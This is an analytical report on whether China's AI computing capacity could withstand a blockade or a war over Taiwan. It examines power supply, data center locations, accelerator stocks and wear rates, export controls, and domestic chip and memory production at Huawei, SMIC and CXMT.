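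Forecasts of how much power Chinese data centers will use in 2030 differ widely. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected an increase of about 175 TWh from 2024, or roughly 170 percent, which implies a total of around 280 TWh. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicts 774 TWh, or about 6 percent of Chinese electricity consumption, according to the IET's *China data centres to use nearly three times UK total electricity*. Even under the higher forecast, data centers would not be a dominant user of power. Both forecasts assume a supply of new chips that an embargo would reduce.

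The comparison with the United States also suggests that electricity is not holding China back. Horinger is among the largest AI sites in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. But it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to Yew and Wen (2026) in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*. American developers can wait years for a grid connection, while Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under a year and that chip supply constrains them instead.

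Much of China's new power capacity is needed just to keep up with demand, though. The country's electricity use has grown faster than its economy in each of the past five years, according to research by the brokerage Bernstein cited in The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. A blockade could still cause power cuts in areas where it left supply short of demand.

### How a blockade could still cause power cuts

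Gas is the most likely source of trouble. It supplies little of China's annual electricity, but gas plants can start quickly, and coastal provinces such as Guangdong use them to meet demand on hot evenings, when air conditioners are running and solar output has stopped. A blockade would halt all LNG deliveries, which make up more than a fifth of China's gas. The LNG that normally comes through Hormuz makes up about 7 percent. Gas would still arrive by pipeline from Russia and Central Asia, and the government could send it to power stations and cut off some factories. But it might have to do this in winter, when northern cities need the same gas for heating.

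Coal imports are larger by tonnage, but their loss would probably be easier to manage. Power stations on the southern coast buy coal from Indonesia because it is often cheaper than coal from northern China. They could burn Chinese coal instead, if the mines dug more of it and the railways and coastal ships could carry it south. That would take time, and China has had coal shortages even without a blockade. In the autumn of 2021, shortages led many provinces to cut power to factories.

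Carrying more coal would also take some diesel. Electric trains haul much of the coal from the northern mines to the ports, but trucks cover many of the shorter distances, and the coastal ships burn oil. A distant blockade would not affect those ships, since they never go near the Strait of Malacca. A close blockade would threaten them, but it would also put the blockading navy at much greater risk than a distant one.

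Data centers keep diesel generators for emergencies, and Epoch AI could see the enclosures for them beside the buildings at Horinger. A generator burns about a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour. All of China's accelerators together draw 3.8 GW before cooling, so running them on generators would take about 140,000 barrels of diesel a day. That is about 1 percent of what Chinese refineries processed in August, so the country could supply that much during outages of a few hours or days. Running on diesel permanently would be wasteful, and the army would want the fuel.

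If there were not enough electricity for everyone, the government would have to choose who went without. The official figures for 2025, published by China Information News (2026), show how much room it would have:

| User | Electricity used in 2025 (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and construction | 6,637 | 64% |
| Services | 1,994 | 19% |
| Households | 1,588 | 15% |
| Farming | 149 | 1% |

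Industry and construction use about 200 times as much electricity as the accelerators would, not counting cooling, so cutting their supply by 1 percent would free about twice what the accelerators need. A blockade would also free some electricity without any deliberate cuts, because factories that could no longer export their goods or import their materials would use less. AI would run short of power only if officials gave it lower priority than ordinary manufacturing, or if the spare electricity was in one province and the chips were in another.

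Data centers in some provinces could run short of power while other provinces have plenty. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera for *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that China's grid operators dispatch power mainly province by province. Electricity therefore does not flow freely between provinces. Al Jazeera also reported that most data centers are in and around eastern cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Hove said that power is already hard to get there and that officials have restricted new data centers.

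### Where the data centers are

Since 2022 the government has been trying to move computing inland under a program called Eastern Data, Western Compute. That year the east had 80 percent of China's computing, but 70 percent of the country's renewable energy was in the west. Researchers disagree about how far the program has succeeded.

In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick argue that China's program to move computing west has mostly moved data centers to the edges of rich eastern cities. They cite a 2025 ranking by a government research institute that puts Hebei, the province around Beijing, first, followed by coastal Guangdong and Jiangsu. They count only four of the program's eight official hubs as remote. They also think cheap power is a weak reason to move, since electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400 MW AI data center, and chips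 and construction make up most of it.

*Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) locates the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, far from the coast. Both accounts can be right, because one ranks provinces by total and the other maps the largest sites. The largest sites matter more in a blockade, because a large inland campus like Horinger can hold enough accelerators for a frontier training run.

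Inner Mongolia is also about as safe from a fuel blockade as any place in China. It has some of the country's largest coal mines and some of its largest wind and solar farms, which at times produce more power than the grid can take. Under the energy plan that Beijing released in June, data centers are to connect directly to such farms (an arrangement called green direct connection). New projects in the eight hubs already have to get at least 80 percent of their energy from renewable sources, according to Energy Connects' *Rystad*. Wind and solar output varies, so these sites would still need backup from coal power or batteries, neither of which has to be imported by sea.

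The program has also left spare space in data centers. Irene and Nick describe a computing center outside one western city that had filled less than half of its racks and was using less than 30 percent of its installed servers' capacity. Such centers waste money in peacetime, but in a war the government could truck accelerators to them from coastal cities with power cuts, because they already have grid connections and cooling.

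Moving the staff would be harder. In 2021, 87.5 percent of China's data center specialists worked in the north, east and south of the country, and a cluster of this size needs electricians, cooling engineers and network staff nearby. Inland data centers would also respond more slowly to users in the eastern cities, which is a minor problem for some services but hardly matters for training. A government that wanted to protect AI from power cuts would therefore move training inland first and keep enough chips near the coast to serve its most important users.

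## The accelerators China already holds and what a war would take away

Spare electricity in Inner Mongolia is useful only if China has chips to use it. The argument's third premise is that the accelerators China has now would not last through a long war.

### How many accelerators China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried in 2026 to count every accelerator that Chinese companies own or can rent:

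| How China got the computing | H100e | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia H20 and H800 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B |
| Rented in overseas data centers | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | newer Nvidia chips |
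| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, make up nearly half of that figure. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100e.

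The smuggling figure is much shakier. For 2024, ChinaTalk used a median of 140,000 chips, which CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, had extrapolated from known cases. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation that picked random values for the unknowns 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100e. That was 30 percent higher than the 240,000 the same simulation had given before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

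Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, but much smuggling goes undetected. Using Epoch AI's median instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the stock inside China from 1.8 million H100e to 2.0 million.

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the work the chips do. He estimated that serving all of China's AI users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Inference chips are in use perhaps 55 percent of the time, so China would need about 431,000 H100e for inference, and he added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. This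 also gave him a total of 2.8 million H100e.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on 20 percent of the chips working. Corvino's method gives 1.9 million if 30 percent are working and 5.6 million if 10 percent are.

Two other figures support ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China, which is 9 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. In October, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk took some of its numbers from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not fully independent. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 does about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the speech used that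 measure, China had about 1.6 million H100e.

### What a war would remove at once

China would probably lose its rented computing first. This makes up 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total, and most of it is in Southeast Asia. The biggest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In a war, Washington could order American cloud companies to disconnect their Chinese customers. A neutral government might let Chinese tenants stay in other data centers, but the operators would risk losing American chips and support.

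The time signals take to travel between China and rented chips abroad hardly matters for a training run inside a single Malaysian data center, which only has to receive the training data and send back the finished weights. The delay would be a serious problem for a run split between Malaysia and Shanghai, and ChinaTalk cited it in doubting that Chinese laboratories could use rented chips for large training runs. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks the training may have happened abroad. If so, a war would take away a larger share of China's training capacity than of its computing in general.

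The US government is already trying to cut off this access in peacetime. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold.

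Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above that level have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses too. If the rule works, Chinese laboratories would have less computing at the start of a later war, but they would also have less rented computing that could be cut off.

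### The Nvidia H200 sales

ChinaTalk's count includes smuggled H200s but not legal orders for them. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has more memory. President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had agreed that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the chips passed through the United States, where the government would collect 25 percent.

From December 2025 through May 2026, Chinese buyers and their suppliers sought licenses for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. The Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) listed 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI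 chips for China* (Mark, 2026) reported on December 2 that about 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. If all of them had arrived, they would have increased the computing power inside China by about a third.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export licensing, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. In August Chinese regulators began to grant import licenses case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.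 In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported data center revenue for the quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, or 4 to 5 percent of the computing inside China. In a war, Beijing would presumably drop its own restrictions and move any chips in Hong Kong to places with enough power.

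Nvidia stopped selling Hopper chips to China in November. Huang resigned, and his interim successor, Colette Kress, announced the halt on November 17. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no Hopper sales to China.

The American government is also divided over the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's own licensing office, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November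 rule. Some senators want Congress to review licenses for advanced chips, so H200 sales look unlikely to restart for now.

### What would be left, and who has it

About 1.8 million H100e would remain inside China, plus any licensed H200s that had arrived. Chinese chips make up half of that, and Huawei made more than three-quarters of those.

No public source shows how much AI compute each Chinese company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats all Chinese customers as a single group. The five largest American owners hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, while China's owners include large internet companies, universities and operators of small data centers. Quartz reported plans to put more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into some three dozen data centers in China's western deserts, an average of about 3,000 each. C4ADS (2026), which investigates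 illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in seven months, hidden inside larger contracts.

Scattered chips cannot easily work together on one training run. Each accelerator processes a small part of the data, and every few seconds they all have to combine their results before any of them can continue. Ordinary lines between cities cannot carry this traffic the way short, fast cables inside a data center can. Companies can link a few large sites with dedicated fiber, but they could hardly do the same for hundreds of small ones. Mixing chips is also a problem because fast ones have to wait for slow ones, and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software. To build a large cluster, the government would have to requisition chips of the same kind, move them to one place and connect them with a new network.

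The H800s, the smuggled Nvidia chips and Huawei's 910Cs are the best suited to training, and they total about 1.07 million H100e. Huawei's campus at Horinger has only 81,000 H100e. Most of the other chips are more useful for inference. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving models, despite its slow arithmetic, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

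### How fast the chips would wear out

Many failures do no lasting damage. A memory error or a frozen program can stop a training run, but a restart usually fixes it. Fans, cables and power supplies also break, but Chinese manufacturers can supply most of those. If the logic die or the high-bandwidth memory fails, the owner usually loses the whole accelerator, because the manufacturer seals both into one package, which makes it hard to replace only the faulty part.

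Little public data exists on permanent accelerator losses. The best-known evidence dates from 2024, when *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of them and faults in high-bandwidth memory caused 72. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a different accelerator, Meta would have lost 1.3 percent of its accelerators in 54 days, equivalent to 9 percent a year. The real rate of permanent loss was almost certainly lower, because technicians can often return a failed accelerator to service.

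Nobody has published a comparable figure for China's mixture of chips. The table therefore uses 9 percent as a severe case and 5 percent as a milder assumption. It starts from 1.8 million H100e and adds no new chips:

| Time since the war began | Left at 5% a year | Left at 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% (1.71 million) | 91% (1.64 million) |
| 3 years | 86% (1.54 million) | 75% (1.36 million) |
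| 5 years | 77% (1.39 million) | 62% (1.12 million) |

Even in the severe case, China would still have three-quarters of its computing power after three years, so wear alone would not stop it from running its present models in a war of that length. To replace the first year's losses, Chinese factories would have to add 90,000 to 160,000 H100e. The loss rate would probably rise as the chips aged, but China acquired most of them only in 2024 and 2025.

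Losing the makers' support would make repairs harder, but some Chinese owners already manage without it. Nvidia would not service smuggled clusters, which account for about a quarter of the computing power in China. It is unclear how well other engineers can repair them, according to ChinaTalk.

Technicians would also have to take parts from broken machines. Many AI servers hold eight accelerators. If 5 percent of accelerators failed at random each year, 86 percent would still work after three years, but only 29 percent of these servers would still have all eight working without repairs. Technicians could move good accelerators from some damaged servers into others, so nearly all the survivors could run in complete machines. The parts have to match, though, which limits swaps because China owns more than a dozen types of accelerator.

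China's stock of AI chips would fall behind the rest of the world's much faster than it wore out. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that pace and China's did not grow at all, China's share would drop from 10 percent to 4 percent in one year and to 1.6 percent in two, even if none of its chips failed. A war over Taiwan would slow chip production elsewhere too, so China's share would fall more slowly than this.

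### What the remaining chips could do

Running the present models would take 431,000 H100e by Corvino's estimate, less than a quarter of the computing inside China. But demand is growing fast. In his middle scenario it rises fivefold during 2026, and on the same assumptions inference would then need about 2.2 million H100e, more than China has at home. Better software could reduce that number, but the government might still have to ration access. Cutting off casual users would save very little, since Corvino estimates that 300 million people asking a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100e between them. Business customers used about 50,000, so rationing would have to include them.

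Training another model of the present size would also be possible. Pre-training one takes about 2.4×10^25 operations, an estimate based on the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. At peak, an H100 performs about 2×10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Suppose that a laboratory has 100,000 of them and that 30 percent of their peak speed goes into useful work:

- 100,000 × 2×10^15 × 0.3 = 6×10^19 useful operations a second.
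- 2.4×10^25 ÷ 6×10^19 = 400,000 seconds, or about five days.

With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take about nine days and use about 11 million H100-hours, but laboratories also need chips for experiments, failed runs and post-training. Corvino estimated that all Chinese training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. That is probably too low now, because he based it on DeepSeek V3, a 2024 model that took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, about a quarter of the total for the run above. Four times his estimate would be about 1.2 billion hours, which 170,000 H100e could supply at 80 percent of capacity all year. After three years of losses of 9 percent a year, China would still have about 800,000 H100e in the types best suited to training, though not all of them in large clusters.

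Much larger models would be harder to train. A training run ten times as big would take the same 100,000 H100s about 46 days, which a laboratory could manage. A run a hundred times as big would take them 15 months. To finish that run in 46 days, China would need a million H100s in one linked system, which is equivalent to nearly all the computing power it now has in chips suited to training.

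## How many accelerators China can make by itself

Chinese factories would have to add 90,000 to 160,000 H100e in the first year of a war just to replace the accelerators that wore out. The argument's fourth premise is that they can't make enough without foreign memory, chemicals and machines. China has trouble getting enough memory even in peacetime, when its factories can still import chemicals and spare parts, so this section starts with peacetime output.

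### From wafer to finished accelerator

A Huawei Ascend passes through three kinds of factory:

1. **Logic.** SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints circuits on round silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines that would close this gap.
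2. **Memory.** CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. To turn DRAM into high-bandwidth memory, a factory has to thin the dies, run vertical connections through them and stack eight or more on top of one another.
3. **Packaging.** A packaging company mounts the logic and memory side by side on a base of fine wiring and seals them into one unit. China is strong here, because foreign chipmakers have outsourced this work to companies such as JCET and Tongfu for decades.

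The whole process takes SMIC and its partners about eight months, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei would therefore still receive chips that SMIC had started in peacetime for some months after a war began. Any extra chips ordered during the war would take about eight months to make.

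### The foreign stockpile

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, used logic dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei got the dies through a shell company, in breach of export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 2.9 million of these dies and projected that they would run out by about the middle of 2026.

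Chinese companies bought most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally. The United States announced HBM controls on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. With earlier purchases and other suppliers, China collected about 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

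Epoch AI estimated how much of this was left for 2026:

- Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- Its production through the end of 2025 would have used 7.6 million, assuming that one package in five failed.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.
- Huawei probably also used smuggled memory in 2025, which would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

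That makes 430,000 more 910Cs, and then the stockpile is gone.

### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's model, published in September, adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, nearly twice the 800,000 of 2025:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
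| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI gives only the total in H100 equivalents (H100e), so this report splits it by counting each 950 as half an H100 and assigning the rest to the 910Cs. By this estimate, chips with foreign memory supply more than 40% of the computing power, and Chinese memory supports about 500,000 H100e a year.

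By the same model, Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei. These percentages assume peace, because a war over Taiwan would disrupt Nvidia's production too.

Two of the four rows rest on weak evidence. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a reported production plan, and companies often fall short of such plans.

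Even so, the 950PR suggests that a missing part does not always stop production. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026, probably uses such memory. Huawei designed the chip for reading users' requests, the job where slow memory matters least. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will make more than a million Ascends that year without the newly smuggled memory.

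### Why memory is the scarcest part

The 950PR and the 950DT use the same logic dies and do the same arithmetic, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes of data a second and the 950PR only 1.6. Writing answers depends on that speed, so Huawei still needs HBM, which is hard to produce because its layers must be stacked. If a factory adds each of eight layers correctly 95 percent of the time, about 66 percent of its stacks will work. At 85 percent per layer, only about 27 percent will.

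In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) put CXMT's HBM3E yield, the share of chips that meet specifications, at 20 to 30 percent. SK Hynix gets about 70 percent. HBM3E is the type of memory that earns SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron most of their HBM revenue, but in tests CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months, because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory to make more accelerators. If CXMT reached SK Hynix's yield, it would get almost three times as much usable memory from the same wafers.

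This timetable makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic for 2026. Each 950DT needs four stacks of HBM, so that many chips would need about a million stacks. But Huawei designed the 950DT's memory itself and has not revealed who makes it, so CXMT may be producing it separately from the HBM3E in the Reuters report. Huawei also has to share CXMT's output, since Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, are testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

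Prices show the same shortage. Huawei's quotes for the 950DT rose 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters (*China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. Liang (*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out in China by late August. Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to Popa (*CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026).

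HBM is probably not the only constraint, though. The 950PR contains no HBM, yet its price has risen from 60,000 yuan in January to more than 80,000. Buyers who can't get a 950DT may be buying the 950PR instead, or there may also be shortages of ordinary memory, logic dies or packaging.

### How die size affects the yield

Specks of dust and printing errors fall on a wafer more or less at random, and one in the wrong place ruins a die. A large die is more likely to catch one. The simplest formula for the share of good dies is

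Y = exp(−D·A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². With 0.2 defects per square centimeter:

- For the 910C's die, Y = exp(−0.2 × 6.65) = 26 percent.
- For the 950's die, Y = exp(−0.2 × 4.00) = 45 percent.

Ignoring waste at the edge, a standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 of the larger 910C dies or 177 of the smaller 950 dies. Of these, 28 of the larger dies would work, enough for 14 chips, or 79 of the smaller ones, enough for about 40. The 950 has weaker specifications than the 910C, but a wafer yields about 20 H100e when made into 950s and only 11 when made into 910Cs. This probably explains why Huawei shrank the dies when it moved from TSMC's wafers to SMIC's.

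SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, so the figure of 0.2 defects per square centimeter is an assumption. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70 percent, which implies a density of 0.26. At that density, the yields fall to 18 and 35 percent, which strengthens the case for small dies.

### Whether SMIC has logic capacity to spare

The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 27,000 wafers a year, or 2,200 a month, at 40 chips per wafer. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware described a plan to raise output fivefold in two years to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The 950s would take 4 percent of capacity at 60,000 wafers a month, or 11 percent at 20,000.

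However, demand for SMIC's capacity suggests that it has little to spare. Fifteen companies are competing for its 7 nm-class capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). The yield formula also doesn't account for dies that work but run too slowly, or packages that fail later. So SMIC already uses most of the "spare" capacity for something else, and a government would have to take it from other customers.

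The obvious way to free capacity for accelerators is to make fewer phone processors. SMIC has given most of its advanced lines to these chips, whose small dies yield better and make more business sense. Patel and colleagues saw no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making so many, since other Chinese phone brands could buy their processors from TSMC. A war over Taiwan would cut those brands off from TSMC too, and they would all turn to SMIC. But people can keep an old phone for a few more years, and a government at war could make them do so. Phone chips of all kinds brought in 17 percent of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). Dropping foreign customers would free less capacity, because China already accounted for 90.8 percent of revenue in the third quarter, according to Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic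 chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

If SMIC gave half of even 20,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950, it could make dies for 4.8 million chips a year, equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s. China would have far too little HBM for them, so most would have to use ordinary memory, as the 950PR does. CXMT can supply ordinary memory more easily, since HBM takes less than a tenth of its wafers. Chinese packaging companies would also have to package more than three times as many Ascends as in 2026. A crash program could therefore produce a great deal of theoretical computing power, but most of the chips would process prompts well and generate answers slowly.

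Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. SMIC was still making the 950PR this year, so Huawei's plants have yet to contribute much.

### Growth through 2028

CXMT plans to make far more HBM. Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adds a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller Chinese company, and assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. It also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent to 65 percent as other Chinese designers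 grow.

On these assumptions, Huawei could make just under a million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about eight times as much as in 2026. Nvidia would make nearly a hundred million, so Huawei's share would still be about 1 percent. The reason for the gap would change, though:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
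| Combined advantage | about 200 times | about 100 times |

More memory would help Huawei less and less, because the chips using it would fall further behind Nvidia's. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding, but it doesn't expect to do so in an Ascend before 2030. Huawei does better on the speed at which its chips move data, which is the more useful comparison for generating answers. By that measure, its 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

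As long as HBM is the limit, switching to Huawei's Ascend 960 would lower the total computing power that China could build, unless Huawei also sold a version with less memory. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced in September that the 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of its original schedule, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026). Huawei says that each generation will have twice the computing power of the last, but the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, so it needs more silicon to do this. It also has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to *Huawei* (2026) on HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian site, while Epoch AI expects this year's 950DTs to have 96. Huawei would therefore need three times the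 memory for a chip that is twice as fast.

### Linking weaker chips together

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends with optical cables so they can share one job, and a new system, due this quarter, links 8,192. Nvidia's comparable unit has 72 chips. In its larger systems, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so the software has to keep most of the traffic between neighbors. Wang said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identified these as 910C systems. If all of them have 384 chips, they contain about 384,000 chips in total.

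Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan thinks that such systems are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). They can get more useful work out of each chip, but they don't increase the number of chips. A CloudMatrix 384 also draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, though China can supply that power more easily than most countries.

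Accelerators also need other chips around them. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make the network switches for its linked systems, as well as its server processors. Huawei was probably stockpiling the switches. If China lost access to chips made in Taiwan, SMIC would have to make both once stocks ran out, using the same advanced production lines that make Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

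### What steady production would do for China's stock

Suppose that a war begins with 1.8 million H100e in China and that factories simply hold their 2026 output, without the foreign memory. The table compares three levels of production:

| New chips each year | Stock after 3 years, losing 5% a year | Stock after 3 years, losing 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
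| Chinese HBM only (120,000 H100e) | 1.9 million | 1.7 million |
| Chinese HBM and ordinary memory (500,000 H100e) | 3.0 million | 2.7 million |

Chips with Chinese HBM would roughly replace the ones that wore out. Adding the 950PR would increase the stock by half or more in three years, although much of the increase would come from chips with slow memory. Neither case includes CXMT's planned growth or any production lines switched from phone chips. Judging by memory and factory capacity alone, China could make enough accelerators to keep its present models running, and probably enough to expand. It could not come close to matching the 2.5-fold yearly growth in world chip sales since 2024.

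These totals depend on the factories running at their 2026 rate for three years. CXMT's expansion is more vulnerable than its current output because it needs new machines. CXMT still buys some of the most important ones from Japan, including equipment for the vertical connections in HBM.

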